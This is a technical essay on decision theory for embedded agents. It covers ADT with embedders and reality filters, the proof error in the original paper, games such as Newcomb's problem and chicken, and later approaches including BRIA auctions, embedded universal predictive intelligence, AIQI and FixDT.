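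A commenter suggested lowering the values of more complicated embedders, as some algorithms do when choosing among infinitely many slot machines. If the deduction grew with k and eventually exceeded 0.5, the agent would stop pressing. Appel's version doesn't include such a deduction. It also treats every day as a separate decision, so it can't plan a sequence of actions whose benefit comes only at the end.

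### Taking one box

In Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), LIDT learns to take both boxes and earns $1,000 a day. To run ADT on this problem, the designer can supply a "responsive embedder", which uses the input action both as the agent's choice and as the behaviour that the predictor forecasts. Because the forecast then matches the input action, the payoff is $1,000,000 for "take one box" and $1,000 for "take both".

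The agent that optimises within this embedder takes one box, and the market learns that it does. The embedder's value is therefore $1,000,000 (divided by a constant to keep it below 1). If ADT acts on this embedder, it takes one box every day, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent receives $1,000,000 a day. The embedder's forecast is correct, so the embedder keeps passing the filter. Unlike under policy selection, the agent doesn't have to ignore its extra computing power, because it never considers what it would gain by surprising the predictor.

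This depends on which other embedders are on the list. Suppose the list also contains a "fixed embedder", in which the input action changes which boxes the agent takes but not the forecast. Suppose also that the predictor is the agent's own market on the same day, and that it puts $1,000,000 × p into the opaque box when its price for "the agent takes one box" is p. Both embedders give the right payoff on average for what the agent actually does. Under the fixed embedder, the best action is to take both boxes, with a value of 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars, which is more than $1,000,000 when p is above 0.999.

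The agent therefore takes one box when p is below 0.999 and both when it is above. The price behaves like one of the coins described earlier and settles at 0.999. The agent's average income is

0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $1,000 = $999,001.

The fixed embedder costs the agent only $999 a day in this case, but the same conflict between two plausible embedders costs much more in other games.

Appel was about 90 percent sure that ADT also handles XOR blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. In the hitchhiker problem, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only after predicting that the traveller will pay once they reach town. ADT does not pay in counterfactual mugging. A commenter proposed using little computing power to choose which agent to imitate, then running that agent with more. As with policy selection, this leaves open how early to choose.

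### The error in the original proof

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* (Demski, 2017) describes the two algorithms in the original paper. SADT takes a single embedder and a set of strategies, and imitates the strategy with the highest expected payoff in that embedder. DDT finds an embedder for SADT by choosing optimistically among those that seem equivalent to the real problem.

In the paper, strategies could output probabilities instead of definite actions, and the paper's guarantees needed several conditions:

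- Each embedder had to be continuous, giving nearly equal payoffs to agents that behave in nearly the same way.
- Each strategy had to converge to a single probability distribution over actions.
- Each embedder had to converge to a single payoff when given such a strategy.
- The agent had to choose by a continuous rule, which divides its probability among strategies that look almost equally good.

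Appel points out that these conditions exclude most games. They even exclude the task of predicting a sequence of bits, where a good strategy may have to keep changing its answer.

The paper's main theorem about SADT was that it dominates every strategy available to it. An agent's regret relative to another agent is how much less total payoff it has received. It dominates the other agent if this regret grows more slowly than the number of days, so that its average daily shortfall tends to zero or below.

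The proof groups all strategies that have equal payoffs in the limit. It correctly shows that SADT ends up mixing only strategies from the best group. But its conclusion that SADT behaves more and more like each strategy in that group doesn't follow, because two strategies can have the same payoff but choose quite different actions.

In Appel's counterexample, an agent and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the agent earns 1 if they match. The opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent, so "always heads" and "always tails" each earn 1. The continuous rule divides its probability equally between these two strategies, so the agent and the opponent each toss a fair coin. They match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the agent earns half as much on average as it would with either constant strategy. In the comments beneath Appel's revision, a defender of the original proof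 accepted that the step was wrong.

The revised agent takes one definite action each day, so in the matching game its embedder gives both players the same action and they always match. But in another game, the agent that optimises within a correct embedder does far worse than a constant strategy.

An agent has to take either a plain box or a shiny one, and values the shiny box itself at $10. A predictor works out which box the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. This is a version of a problem by the LessWrong user drnickbone. The embedder for this game holds the predictor's forecast fixed, because the forecast is about the optimising agent, not about whatever strategy is put into the embedder.

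Let s be the market's probability that the agent takes the shiny box. The plain box holds the money whenever the agent is going to take the shiny one, so a strategy of always taking the plain box expects 1000s dollars. Always taking the shiny box brings 10 + 1000(1 − s). If s is high, the plain box looks better and the agent takes it. If s is low, it takes the shiny box. The price settles where the two are equal:

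1000s = 10 + 1000(1 − s), so s = 0.505.

Each constant strategy would then earn an average of $505 a day. The agent always takes the empty box, so it earns only the $10 that comes with the shiny one. It takes the shiny box on 50.5 percent of days, for an average of $5.05 a day. (Appel's figures of 50.25 percent, $502.50 and $5.025 do not solve this equation.) The market's estimates are all correct, because a program can verify afterwards that the other box held $1,000. An agent that used conditional expectations would see that whichever box it takes is empty, and would take the shiny one for $10.

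This problem doesn't apply to the original paper, as a commenter pointed out, because the paper's theorem is about the limit of the agent's behaviour as a tolerance shrinks to zero. No program can compute that limit in general, so no predictor in an embedder could simulate the agent. Appel agreed, so the matching game remains the counterexample to the original theorem.

### Which environments are fair?

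No agent can do well against a predictor that singles it out for punishment, so theorems about good decisions usually cover only fair problems. In the original paper, a problem counted as fair if all agents that took the same action got the same result. The shiny-box problem meets this definition even though the predictor has arranged the money to harm one particular agent, because anyone who takes the plain box on a given day gets whatever is in it.

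Appel therefore proposed a narrower condition. An embedder F is regret-free if, for every embedder G, the difference

E_n(F_n(opt_F)) − E_n(F_n(opt_G))

does not stay or keep returning below zero by any fixed margin. In other words, an agent facing F would not do better in the long run by optimising for some other environment. The shiny-box embedder fails this test. An agent that optimised for an imaginary world where only the plain box pays would earn $505 in F, while the agent that optimises for F earns $5.05.

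The problem becomes regret-free if the predictor forecasts the agent that is actually choosing. Every agent then finds its box empty and gets either $0 or $10. But the definition is asymmetric because it permits environments that punish agents other than the one that optimises within F. Appel considered defining fairness relative to each agent, but some intuitively fair games would then count as unfair relative to simple agents.

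To replace the failed theorem, Appel conjectured that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, then ADT dominates opt_F for every embedder F that keeps passing the reality filter.

Part of the argument works. Let F be the correct embedder, and suppose the agent is nearly certain to act on another embedder, G, because G has a clearly higher value. The agent then takes the action opt_G. Both embedders pass the filter, so both give about the right payoff for opt_G, and V_n(G) is close to the payoff F gives it. Since F is regret-free, that payoff can't be much above V_n(F). So G's value could not have been clearly higher, and any market that priced it higher would lose money to a trader.

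The argument fails when several embedders have almost the same value and the market can't predict which one the agent will use. The trader would then need bets conditional on the agent's choice, which are priced differently from unconditional bets. Appel found a game of chicken in which this happens.

### Does the agent crash into itself?

With Appel's payoffs for chicken, a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, 0.8 for swerving, and 0 for a crash. Demski argued in 2017 that two ADT agents would both go straight. His argument considers three embedders, each of which puts the input strategy in the first driver's seat:

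| Embedder | Second driver | Payoff for always going straight |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Uses the input strategy too | 0 |
| Spoofer | An ADT agent that believes it faces the input strategy | 1 |
| Delusion | An ADT agent that believes it faces an ADT agent | Depends on what ADT agents do |

In the spoofer, the second driver learns that its opponent never swerves, so it swerves, and the first driver earns 1 by going straight. If the input is the ADT agent itself, all three embedders describe the real game. Demski therefore expected all three to pass the reality filter. The spoofer has the highest value, so both agents act on it. Each goes straight as if it moved first, and they crash.

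Demski considered whether this flaw is inseparable from ADT's success in ASP. In both games, ADT assumes that copying another agent's strategy would earn it the same payoff. If the two are inseparable, correcting this assumption would make ADT take both boxes. But he decided that the agent was only using the model it had been given, and that the filter should not have accepted that model. The filter tests an embedder with the ADT agent as input. He thought it should use the strategy the agent finally selects as input instead. The spoofer would fail that test because it gives 1 for going straight, when the real payoff is 0. A commenter on *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* proposed requiring three things to be approximately equal: the embedder's payoff for the selected strategy, its payoff for the agent itself, and the real utility.

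Appel replied in 2018 that the agents don't crash. If they settled on going straight, they would keep getting 0 while the spoofer kept giving 1 for going straight, so the spoofer would fail the filter. Under both the copy and delusion embedders, swerving is the better action against someone who goes straight, so the agents would swerve, which contradicts the assumption. Appel said the original argument came from using the name "ADT" for both the real driver, which has three embedders, and the driver inside the spoofer, which has only one.

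This reply relies on a change in the revised version, where embedders take actions as input. The filter therefore tests the spoofer with "go straight", which is close to the test Demski wanted. A commenter objected that an embedder can instead take a whole agent as input and distinguish two agents that act alike. If the input is ADT, the second driver sees an ADT agent and both crash, as in reality, but if the input is a program that never swerves, the second driver swerves. This embedder passes the filter and still gives 1 for copying the program that never swerves.

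Appel answered that the original paper's continuity condition excludes such an embedder. Once ADT always goes straight, it behaves just like the program that never swerves, so a continuous embedder must give both the same payoff. The commenter agreed and concluded that the outcome depends on whether ADT may consider discontinuous embedders. So neither Demski's argument nor Appel's holds for every form of ADT.

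### Two embedders that look equally good

ADT can avoid crashing every day and still do badly. Suppose each driver has a third option of using a random number generator to swerve with probability 0.9. The list contains the copy embedder and the delusion embedder, and both pass the filter because they describe the real game when given the agent's own action.

In the copy embedder, the random option is best. Each driver swerves with probability 0.9, so the expected payoff is

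0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

If the agents always acted on the copy embedder, each would swerve on 90 percent of days. Going straight would then be worth 0.9 in the delusion embedder, which treats the other driver's behaviour as given, so the agents would switch to the delusion embedder. If they always acted on the delusion embedder, each would go straight whenever it expected the other to swerve more than 80 percent of the time. They would settle at swerving 80 percent of the time, where the delusion embedder's value is 0.8, and would switch back to the copy embedder because its value is 0.81.

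So the agents keep using both embedders. Let q be the probability that they act on the copy embedder. On days when they do, they swerve with probability 0.9, and on other days they go straight, so going straight has an expected payoff of 0.9q under the delusion embedder. The two embedders tie at 0.81 when q = 0.9.

The drivers run the same program with the same market, so they always act on the same embedder. On 90 percent of days they both use the random option and get 0.81 on average. On the other 10 percent they both go straight and crash. Their average payoff is

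0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.729.

Both embedders have a value of 0.81, yet the agent falls short of it by 0.081 a day forever, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of days. Appel thought this was the only stable outcome but had not proved it. In September, Appel also couldn't show that the delusion embedder was regret-free, so left the conjecture open. By October, Appel accepted the game as a counterexample.

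### Filters that look at each choice separately

The trouble comes from the delusion embedder's estimate of 0.81 for going straight, which averages over days when the other driver acts on the copy embedder. But when the agent acts on the delusion embedder, so does the other driver, and they crash. Appel's *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (October 2018) compares an embedder's estimated payoff for an action with the market's expected payoff given that the agent acts on that embedder. This comparison explains the title, since putting an action into a model gives a causal estimate of its value, while conditioning on the agent's choice gives an evidential one.

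The agent can't use the conditional estimate in place of the embedder's value. If it did, a wealthy trader could again use bets that lapse to keep the agent from ever acting on a good embedder.

Appel instead adds the comparison to the filters and multiplies it by the probability of the choice. Write "uses G" for the event that the agent acts on embedder G. To pass the repaired reality filter, F must be right about what happens after each choice the agent might make:

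sum over all G of P_n(uses G) × |E_n(F_n(ADT_n) | uses G) − E_n(U_n | uses G)| < δ_n.

The second filter checks F's own recommendation:

P_n(uses F) × |V_n(F) − E_n(F_n(ADT_n) | uses F)| < δ_n.

When the agent almost never makes a choice, the prices conditional on that choice can be nonsense. But the test multiplies these prices by a number close to zero, so they can't exclude an embedder. If the agent never uses F, F passes the second filter and keeps its full value, so the agent has a reason to try it.

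In the game of chicken, the delusion embedder scores 0.1 × |0.81 − 0| = 0.081 on the second filter, so it fails once the tolerance is below 0.081. The copy embedder scores 0.9 × |0.81 − 0.81| = 0 and passes. The delusion embedder can pass again when the agent has almost stopped using it, but the fraction of days on which this happens tends to zero. The agent's average payoff therefore rises towards 0.81.

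### The October theorem

Appel's theorem says that an agent with both filters has sublinear regret relative to opt_F if the finite list contains an embedder F that meets four conditions:

1. The average difference between the utility the market expects and the utility the agent receives tends to zero.
2. The average difference between V_n(F) and the actual payoff of opt_F in F tends to zero.
3. The repaired reality filter for F tends to 1.
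4. The second filter for F tends to 1.

The proof starts from the agent's expected utility, which is the sum, over all embedders G, of the probability that the agent uses G times the utility it expects if it does. The reality filter ensures that the utility it expects if it uses G is close to the payoff that G gives, and the second filter ensures that this payoff is close to V_n(G). The agent uses G only if V_n(G) is at least about V_n(F), because F passes both filters. Its expected utility is therefore at least about V_n(F). The proof then uses the first two conditions to turn this bound on expected utility into one on average payoffs.

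Embedders that clearly fail a filter can't invalidate the argument for long. The agent gives them a value of zero and doesn't use them. If the market kept giving one of them a substantial probability of use, a trader could make unlimited money by betting that it won't be used.

The first two conditions may not hold. Payoffs can arrive in long blocks that all depend on one unpredictable fact, like the blocks of sentences that spoiled the inductor's calibration earlier, and the averages may then never settle. Appel thinks the first condition is more plausible, since the agent learns each day's utility promptly. A trader could enforce it by staking a suitable fraction of its wealth each day, but traders in a standard inductor don't have access to how much they could already have lost. If the designer gave each trader access to its own worst-case wealth, the first condition would hold automatically.

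The third condition holds if the real payoffs come from running F on the agent's action with fresh random bits, but the fourth can still fail. In chicken, for example, the real game could come from the delusion embedder, which fails the second filter if the agent uses it on a fixed share of days. Appel reports that in the known examples of this kind, another embedder is equally accurate and passes. In chicken, one such embedder is the copy embedder, in which the agent's choice also changes the opponent's.

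The second filter requires counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree, and Demski's Dutch book argument in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is an independent reason to want this. But enforcing this agreement brings ADT closer to LIDT. A commenter on Appel's theorem pointed out that LIDT's own conditional expectations could serve as an embedder and would always pass both filters. Any other embedder that the agent regularly uses must agree with those expectations about the action it recommends, so its value can't be higher. The commenter knew of no example in which ADT with these filters does better than LIDT.

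In the Newcomb problem with two embedders, the agent took one box 99.9 percent of the time without the new filters. On those days, the responsive embedder's estimate for taking one box is $1,000,000, but the real payoff is $999,000. The old filter did not detect this gap because it compared only overall averages. The repaired filter compares estimates with payoffs separately for each choice, so the responsive embedder fails once the tolerance is small enough. The fixed embedder passes both filters. The agent eventually takes both boxes on nearly all days, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent's income falls to about $1,000.

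This outcome is consistent with the theorem because the theorem compares the agent only with the one that optimises within the fixed embedder, and that second agent also takes both boxes. The commenter prefers to compare ADT with other strategies in general, as the original paper tried to do. By that measure, the repair prevents the crashes in chicken but gives up the million dollars that made ADT attractive.

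### Letting the list of embedders grow

A designer who doesn't know the environment can't be sure that a finite list of embedders includes a correct one. In 2018, Appel considered adding embedders to the list over time so that every well-behaved computable environment would eventually appear on it, but the proof fails in several places when the list grows. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a later paper with Appel as first author, addresses the problem less directly by bounding the regret of learners whose hypotheses may leave part of the environment unspecified.

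It first splits the agent's expected utility into one part for each embedder. The logical inductor theorem that justifies this step covers only bundles of shares whose total size stays bounded, but the bundle here grows with every new embedder.

As the list of embedders grows, each bet against one that fails the filters also becomes less profitable, because the proof has to cover embedders that the agent uses with smaller and smaller probability. A trader's total profit from these bets may stay finite even if the mistakes never stop. Appel suspected that a trader could get around this by betting against all the failing embedders together.

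The small errors that the filters allow can also add up. If the list gains one embedder a day, it has n embedders on day n, so the total error vanishes only if each error shrinks faster than 1/n. The tolerances must therefore shrink that fast too, and a correct embedder might then fail the filters because the market's prices for it aren't yet accurate enough.

Appel considered this last difficulty the largest. Even for a finite list, the correct embedder's gap tends to zero at an unknown rate, which might be slower than any rate a program can compute. The designer has to choose tolerances that shrink more slowly than the gap, and every attempt to prove that a particular choice is slow enough failed.

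## Learning the value of choices without pricing every sentence

LIDT and ADT both take their values from a market in sentences. Traders in this market lose money when they set bad prices, but in the 5-and-10 problem this did not correct the false value of an untaken action. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) keeps the competition for money, but its programs compete by recommending actions and promising rewards, and the agent never has to assign a probability to a sentence.

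### Two requirements

On each day n, the agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite set of options. It chooses one, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward r_n between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

A hypothesis is a program that does the same job, recommending an option each day and promising a reward for it. The designer picks a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) for that set if it meets two requirements:

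1. **No overestimation.** The agent's average estimate does not exceed its average reward in the long run.
2. **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have tested it and found it wanting. A test is a day on which the agent takes the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the total reward from its tests minus the total it promised for them, and on the days when the agent rejects the higher promise, this record must fall without limit.

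Neither requirement achieves much alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and an agent that always estimates 1 never has to test anything, because no promise can exceed its estimate.

Suppose an agent facing the 5-and-10 problem takes 5 every day and correctly estimates a reward of 0.5. One hypothesis recommends 10 and promises a reward of 1, so the agent has to test it. Every test yields exactly the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent has no grounds for rejecting it. The agent must therefore estimate 1 from some day on. Since it can't overestimate in the long run, its average reward must also approach 1, so it must take 10 on nearly all days.

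A hypothesis that promises nothing for taking 10 has no influence on this agent. The wealthy trader could lower the value of taking 10 by selling, but a hypothesis can only make offers, and a low offer loses to a higher one. A hypothesis could keep the agent at 5 only by promising too much for taking 5, and the agent would discover that the promise was too high when it took 5.

### An auction for each decision

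Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by giving each hypothesis an account and holding an auction every day:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and states the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance. For example, the ith hypothesis on the list might get 1/(n × i²) dollars on day n.

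Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, but the total that the agent hands out each day shrinks to zero.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses. The first recommends taking 5 and promises 0.5, and the second recommends taking 10 and promises 1. Both start with nothing, and the first wins day 1 on a tie. From day 2 it can bid 0.5. After four days, the second has saved 0.52. It bids all of this on day 5, wins, and collects a reward of 1. It can now bid its full promise, so the agent takes 10 from then on.

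A hypothesis that starts with a lot of money can delay this. If it had $100, promised 1 for taking 5 and won every tie, it could keep the agent taking 5 for about 200 days. But it would lose 50 cents each day, whereas the wealthy trader in the sentence market lost nothing.

The auction meets the first requirement because the winning bids can exceed the rewards only by money that came from allowances. It meets the second because a hypothesis can promise more than the winning bid only if it has too little money to bid that much, which means it has less than a dollar. Its allowances add up without limit, so if it has less than a dollar on infinitely many days, it must have lost the rest on the days it won, which are the days that test it.

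The auction also takes far less computation than the standard logical inductor's search for prices. The agent only runs a growing but finite list of hypotheses and picks the highest bid. If each hypothesis takes time proportional to g(n), the agent takes time proportional to g(n) × q(n), where q can be any easily computed function that grows without limit, however slowly.

The extra factor is unavoidable. If a BRIA ran within its hypotheses' time limit, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, because it would never take the recommended option. This argument applies whenever the agent has a real choice and estimates less than 1 on infinitely many days.

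### Exploration returns as testing

When 10 pays the maximum reward of 1, no hypothesis can promise more, so the agent can stop testing. Suppose instead that 5 pays 0.25 and 10 pays 0.5, and that a third hypothesis recommends 5 and promises a reward of 1. The agent then has to keep testing this hypothesis forever.

With the allowances above, the third hypothesis first outbids the others around day 50. Each win costs it about 25 cents and its allowance keeps shrinking, so it wins only five times in the first million days. An agent that explored by taking 5 on one day in a hundred would take it about 10,000 times over the same period. Even with infinitely many false hypotheses on the list, all the allowances over a million days total about $24, which limits how much testing them can cost the agent.

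Keeping the cost of testing low can make a hypothesis wait a very long time to win. If the hypothesis that recommends 10 in the original problem were tenth on the list instead of second, it would need about 3 × 10^21 days to save the 50 cents it needs to win. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would cut the wait to about 660 days but raise the total paid out over a million days to about $3,300. The designer faces the same trade-off as with an exploration rate, and the theory again guarantees nothing about any particular day.

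Testing can also be as dangerous as exploration. If a hypothesis keeps promising a reward of 1 for an action that destroys the agent, a BRIA with lower estimates must eventually try that action. Like LIDT, a BRIA gives no weight to the later days it would lose.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain why the agent can't just follow whichever hypothesis has earned the highest average reward in its tests. Suppose the agent is offered several numbers each day and its reward is the number it picks. One policy picks the largest. Another picks the smallest number above 1/2, if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first policy on days when every number is below 1/2 and the second on days with higher numbers, the second looks better. Promises remove this bias because the agent compares the reward each hypothesis earns with what that hypothesis promised for that day's options.

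Testing policies at random would remove the bias too, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on a source of randomness that the environment can't predict. They also object to the usual standard for randomised learners, which is to minimise regret, or how much more the best option would have paid than the one the agent chose. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second always pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 3/4, and one that always takes the second earns 1/4. But expected regret is p²/4, so always taking the second option minimises regret even though it earns the least.

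### What a BRIA is sure to earn

The argument for the 5-and-10 problem extends to any guaranteed payoff. Suppose an efficient program can compute, each day, a number L_n and an option that pays at least L_n if the agent takes it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward is then at least the average of L_n in the long run. The agent doesn't need a proof that the option pays this much, only a hypothesis that predicts L_n and turns out to be right.

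A BRIA crosses in Troll Bridge, at least when the troll acts only if PA is inconsistent. Crossing then always succeeds, so a hypothesis that recommends it yields the promised reward. The proof of disaster depends on the agent staying if it finds such a proof, and neither requirement makes a BRIA do that.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an offer that refers to the agent. The first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. No logically omniscient agent can choose the better option, because whichever option it knows it will take is the worse one. A BRIA gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first, which always pays 0.5.

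In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor foresees every choice, including the tests, a BRIA learns to take one box because doing so always brings the million. But if the predictor knows only how often the agent has taken one box in the past, a hypothesis can compute what the opaque box holds, recommend taking both boxes and estimate the reward exactly. Its estimates are always correct, so the agent learns to take both boxes and ends up with about $1,000 a day. A BRIA therefore has the same difficulty as LIDT with predictors it can outcompute.

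Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for uncertain payoffs. Suppose an option's average payoff is easy to compute, but nobody with the agent's computing power can pick out days on which the payoff is higher or lower on average. A BRIA then earns at least that average in the long run. For example, on day n the agent might choose between a sure payoff x_n and a payoff equal to the 2^n-th binary digit of π. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the agent learns to choose the digit when x_n is below 1/2 and the sure payoff when it is above.

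The hypothesis behind this result promises slightly less than 1/2. If it promised exactly 1/2, its record would drift up and down at random, and the agent could reject it during its losing streaks. With a promise of 0.49, the record rises by about 0.01 per test, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same argument works for every promise below 1/2.

The requirements allow many outcomes when two BRIAs play each other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2, a player can secure 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every BRIA earns on average at least the amount it can secure, if its hypotheses include the simplest constant ones. They also prove that any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than this can be achieved, to any desired accuracy, by some pair of BRIAs.

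The two players could achieve mutual cooperation by following a shared schedule. On 90 percent of days they both cooperate, which yields them 0.54 a day on average, and each estimates that it will get 0.5. On the remaining days, one player tests the hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects. Each test yields at most 0.2, so the player has grounds to reject all of these hypotheses, including the one that recommends defecting and promises 0.8.

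Each agent cares only about the current round, so this cooperation doesn't come from fear of future punishment. It relies on a testing schedule designed to produce it. The theorem also permits pairs that earn barely more than 0.2, and it doesn't show that two agents using the auction would come to cooperate.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) returns to probabilities but assigns them to universes instead of sentences. A universe is a probability distribution over everything the agent does and observes, including its rewards. The agent starts with a prior over many universes and updates it on its own actions as well as its observations. Like LIDT, the agent values an action by conditioning on taking it, but it also plans ahead and gives later rewards less weight.

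Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the agent's predictions of its whole future converge to the correct ones with probability 1. The first assumption, called a grain of truth, is that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the real universe, which includes the agent. The second, a grain of uncertainty, is that the agent gives every possible history and action a positive probability, so it never has to divide by zero.

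This doesn't make its estimates for untaken actions correct. Suppose an agent facing the 5-and-10 problem starts with three hypotheses, leaving aside tiny weights on others:

| Universe | Prior weight |
|---|---|
| The agent always takes 5, which pays 0.5 | 0.90 |
| The agent acts at random, 5 pays 0.5 and 10 pays 0 | 0.09 |
| The agent acts at random, 5 pays 0.5 and 10 pays 1 | 0.01 |

Only the last two universes are compatible with taking 10, and the agent thinks the pessimistic one is nine times as likely as the other, so it expects 0.1 from taking 10 and 0.5 from taking 5. If it cares only about today's reward, it takes 5. Taking 5 halves the weight of both random universes relative to the first, so the agent becomes ever more certain that it takes 5, but it still expects 0.1 from taking 10. Its prior had a grain of truth, since the real universe is the one in which it always takes 5.

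If this agent plans ahead and values each day's reward at more than 8/9 of the previous day's, it will try 10 once, because a 10 percent chance of earning 1 forever afterwards is worth the risk. It would not try 10 if it believed, like AIXI in the earlier example, that one departure from its usual behaviour would ruin every later day, and it has no exploration rule to correct that belief.

Conditioning on its own actions gives the agent a new way to cooperate. In one of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two identical agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each caring only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that its opponent is a copy of itself, and otherwise treats the opponent's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. Both may start by defecting, but as their moves keep matching, each grows more confident that it faces a copy. With the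 payoffs in the example, an agent cooperates once it is more than 50% confident of this.

With α = 0.2, this happens once policies that would have defected in every round so far have less than a quarter of the prior weight. If policies that always defect have a quarter of the weight or more, the agents defect forever. Both outcomes are what Meulemans and colleagues call subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent makes the best choice according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. They prove that their agents approach such an equilibrium in repeated games, but which one depends on the prior.

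A grain of truth is hard to arrange, because changing the agent's prior changes its behaviour, and so changes the universe that the prior has to include. One solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that can consult it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which can predict programs that use it to make their own predictions. A researcher who works on similar agents places this inductor about halfway between reflective oracles and logical induction. It predicts sequences of actions and observations, whereas a logical inductor predicts the truth of sentences.

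### Predicting the return directly

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), an agent that doesn't model the environment. For each available action, AIQI predicts the return, the total reward over a fixed number of future steps, with later rewards counting for less. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that it explores at a fixed rate by choosing an action at random.

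The agent can't score a prediction immediately. If the return covers three days, the agent doesn't know the return for day 10 until after day 12. AIQI therefore keeps several records of its history, each of which includes a return only once every few days. The gaps are long enough that the agent learns each return before it has to predict the next one in the same record.

Kim and Lee also assume a grain of truth, here meaning that the agent's prior includes the correct predictor of its own returns. They note that reflective oracles can provide such a prior. Under this assumption, the agent's expected return eventually stays within a chosen margin ε of the best possible, with probability 1. If ε is 0.1 and each step's reward counts for 90 percent as much as the previous one's, the theorem allows an exploration rate of up to one step in a thousand and has the agent look at least 66 steps ahead.

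In the 5-and-10 problem, AIQI learns to take the 10 because it sometimes takes the 10 at random. Some randomness is necessary because, by an earlier theorem of Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, no deterministic agent can come within 1/4 of the optimum in every environment. A BRIA can be deterministic because its guarantee is weaker, requiring it only to do well compared with hypotheses whose recommendations earn the rewards they predict.

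AIQI's guarantee compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position. If an exploration step destroys everything of value, the agent counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better. The guarantee also assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not to its policy. When several of these agents play each other, each ends up with a nearly best response to the others' policies. In a prisoner's dilemma where only the current round matters, the best response is to defect.

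AIQI is also limited to learning from its own behaviour. Suppose an action yields a reward only if the agent follows it with a second action, and the agent learns from the records of someone who never did this. It will predict a low return for the first action and avoid it, even if a good planner could see the action's value from the same records. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way in an environment where AIXI succeeds.

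### Choosing what to believe

Demski's *FixDT* (2023), short for fixed-point decision theory, starts from beliefs that influence the events they are about. Suppose a door opens with probability p² when an agent assigns probability p to its opening. A belief of 0.5 would be wrong, because the door would open only a quarter of the time. Only 0 and 1 are fixed points, meaning beliefs that are correct if the agent holds them.

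A logical inductor faces similar situations whenever a sentence refers to its own price, and nothing makes the inductor favour the fixed point that is better for the agent. Under FixDT, the agent considers all the fixed points and adopts the one with the highest expected utility. In the 5-and-10 problem, if the agent acts as it expects to act, certainty that it will take 5 and certainty that it will take 10 are both fixed points. The agent adopts the second because taking 10 pays more, and it does so without conditioning on an action it considers unlikely.

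To do this, the agent has to know how outcomes depend on its beliefs. It can't adopt a belief just to see whether the belief comes true, because it must first expect that belief to be a fixed point. A false idea of what would happen if the agent expected to take 10 could therefore persist, as in the original problem.

### Goals that never produce a reward

A BRIA can pursue a goal about a mathematical sentence if a program settles the sentence in time to give the reward. Its hypotheses may search for proofs or use any other method, and the auction favours whatever works. But the criterion doesn't require estimates for related bets to be consistent with each other, as a logical inductor's prices are in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether changing the criterion could ensure this.

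If an action pays 1 when PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, the agent can never settle the winning hypothesis's account. The designer could instead pay the agent a logical inductor's price for the sentence "PA is consistent", but the agent would then pursue a high price, and the designer would again have to run the market that the auction replaced.

The same limit applies to Meulemans and colleagues' agent and to AIQI, whose rewards are part of what they observe. Meulemans and colleagues' agent could assign a probability to the claim that a machine searching for a contradiction in PA will run forever. But no observation can ever confirm the claim, so no reward can depend on whether it is true. FixDT does not have this limit if the agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor, because the agent's utility can then depend on any sentence the inductor prices.

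## Judging whether a goal about an undecidable sentence guides the agent

A goal about an undecidable sentence φ never produces a reward, but the agent can still act on a logical inductor's limiting credence in φ. The agent in the build-or-rest example acted on that credence, so in one sense the goal guided it. But a different inductor would have given a different credence, so such an agent may be pursuing φ, or it may just be following a number that depends on which inductor someone happened to choose.

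We can decide between these descriptions by changing something about φ and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. As before, φ is the sentence that PA is consistent, building is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise, and resting is always worth 0.4. We can reverse the goal, change the truth of φ without changing any proof, offer the agent information about φ, or add φ to the axioms.

### Four tests of the goal

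Suppose the price of φ tends to 0.7, so that the agent eventually builds every day. If the designer instead rewards building when φ is false, the value of building tends to 0.3, because the limiting prices of a sentence and its negation sum to 1. The agent then eventually rests every day, so reversing the goal reverses its behaviour.

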